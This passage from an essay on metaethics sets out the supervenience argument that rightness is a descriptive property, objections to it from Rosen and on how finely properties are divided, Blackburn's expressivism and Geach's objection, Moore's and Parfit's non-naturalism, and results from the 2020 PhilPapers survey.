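1. No two possible acts are exactly alike descriptively and different morally.
2. For each possible right act, take a complete description of it and its surroundings, without moral words, and join all these descriptions with "or". Call the result D.
3. Every right act satisfies D, because D includes its description.
4. Any act that satisfies D is exactly like some right act, so by step 1 it is right too.
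5. So in every possible case, an act is right if and only if it satisfies D.
6. If two predicates apply to the same things in every possible case, they stand for the same property.
7. So rightness is the descriptive property for which D stands.

The argument does not need Beth's theorem, because D may be infinitely long, but for the same reason it would not give the officer a definition she could use. It is aimed at Moore's view that goodness is an extra property. Jackson and Pettit cite Bart Streumer's 2017 book, *Unbelievable Errors*, for a fuller version. Streumer, however, concluded that there are no normative properties. He argued that they would have to be descriptive if there were any, but that for other reasons they cannot be descriptive. The supervenience argument therefore supports a reduction only for someone who already believes that some acts are right.

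Most objections are to step 6. The number 2 is necessarily the only even prime and the only whole number whose cube is 8. Yet being an even prime seems to be a different property from having 8 as one's cube, since the first concerns divisors and the second concerns multiplication. If these are two properties, rightness and D may be two as well. Jackson would say that the two descriptions pick out one property. Neither side can prove its case by examples, because they disagree about how finely to divide properties, and it is hard to see what besides convenience would settle that.

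Gideon Rosen has questioned step 1 instead. He suggests that basic moral principles may hold with a necessity of their own, weaker than the necessity with which water is H₂O. If so, it is possible, in the widest sense, for two universes to be exactly alike in what people do and differ only in their moral principles, so that cruelty is wrong in one and not in the other. This blocks the argument, but many people will find it harder to believe than the conclusion it avoids.

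### Explaining the talk and not the facts

Simon Blackburn thought we could explain why the moral depends on the descriptive without identifying the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* quotes his aim to ask for nothing beyond "a natural world, and patterns of reaction to it". As an expressivist, he held that someone who calls cruelty wrong is voicing disapproval of it, not reporting that she disapproves. If moral claims were reports of the speaker's attitudes, two people who disagreed about cruelty could both be telling the truth.

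The view that moral judgments express attitudes explains Hume's gap, since describing an act and condemning it are different things to do. Moore's question stays open because no description commits a speaker to an attitude. The people of the two Earths disagree because one side approves of what the other opposes. The view also explains supervenience. We have moral attitudes to guide our choices by features of acts that we can detect, and a person who condemned one of two exactly similar acts and praised the other would defeat that purpose.

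The standard objection, which Peter Geach published in 1965, concerns sentences that contain moral words but condemn nothing.

1. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. But someone who asserts only the first line may not disapprove of lying. If "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval in the second line but not in the first, it seems to mean different things in the two lines, and then the conclusion should not follow.

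Blackburn answered in 1984 that the premise "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" expresses disapproval of condemning lying while tolerating getting one's brother to lie. A person who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion then has the combination of attitudes she disapproves of. Critics replied that such a person only fails to meet her own standards, like someone who disapproves of gossip but gossips, whereas a person who accepts the premises of a valid argument and denies its conclusion contradicts herself. Later expressivists have developed more elaborate logics of attitudes. A reducer doesn't need them, because on her account "lying is wrong" describes lying in both premises.

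Some philosophers avoid both translation and expressivism by holding, with Moore and Parfit, that moral facts are of their own kind. They have no trouble with Geach's argument, the open question or the burning hotel. Jackson and Pettit object that we have no reason to think anything has such properties. They add that if some things did, it would be hard to explain how anyone knew which ones, or how speakers of English and Croatian came to pick out the same property. Defenders of this view also need to explain why goodness, if it is a separate property, can never vary without some difference in ordinary facts.

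Parfit replied that moral truths resemble mathematical ones, which we can know by reasoning although numbers have no effects on us. The comparison may be a good one, but it does not yet explain moral knowledge, because philosophers still disagree about how to answer Benacerraf's question of how anyone knows that 28 is a perfect number.

Philosophers remain about as divided over ethics as over consciousness. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, about 32% of respondents accepted or leaned towards naturalist moral realism and 27% towards non-naturalist moral realism. About 21% favoured constructivism, which holds that moral truths depend on what suitably placed people would agree to or endorse, 11% favoured expressivism, and 5% thought that moral claims are false.
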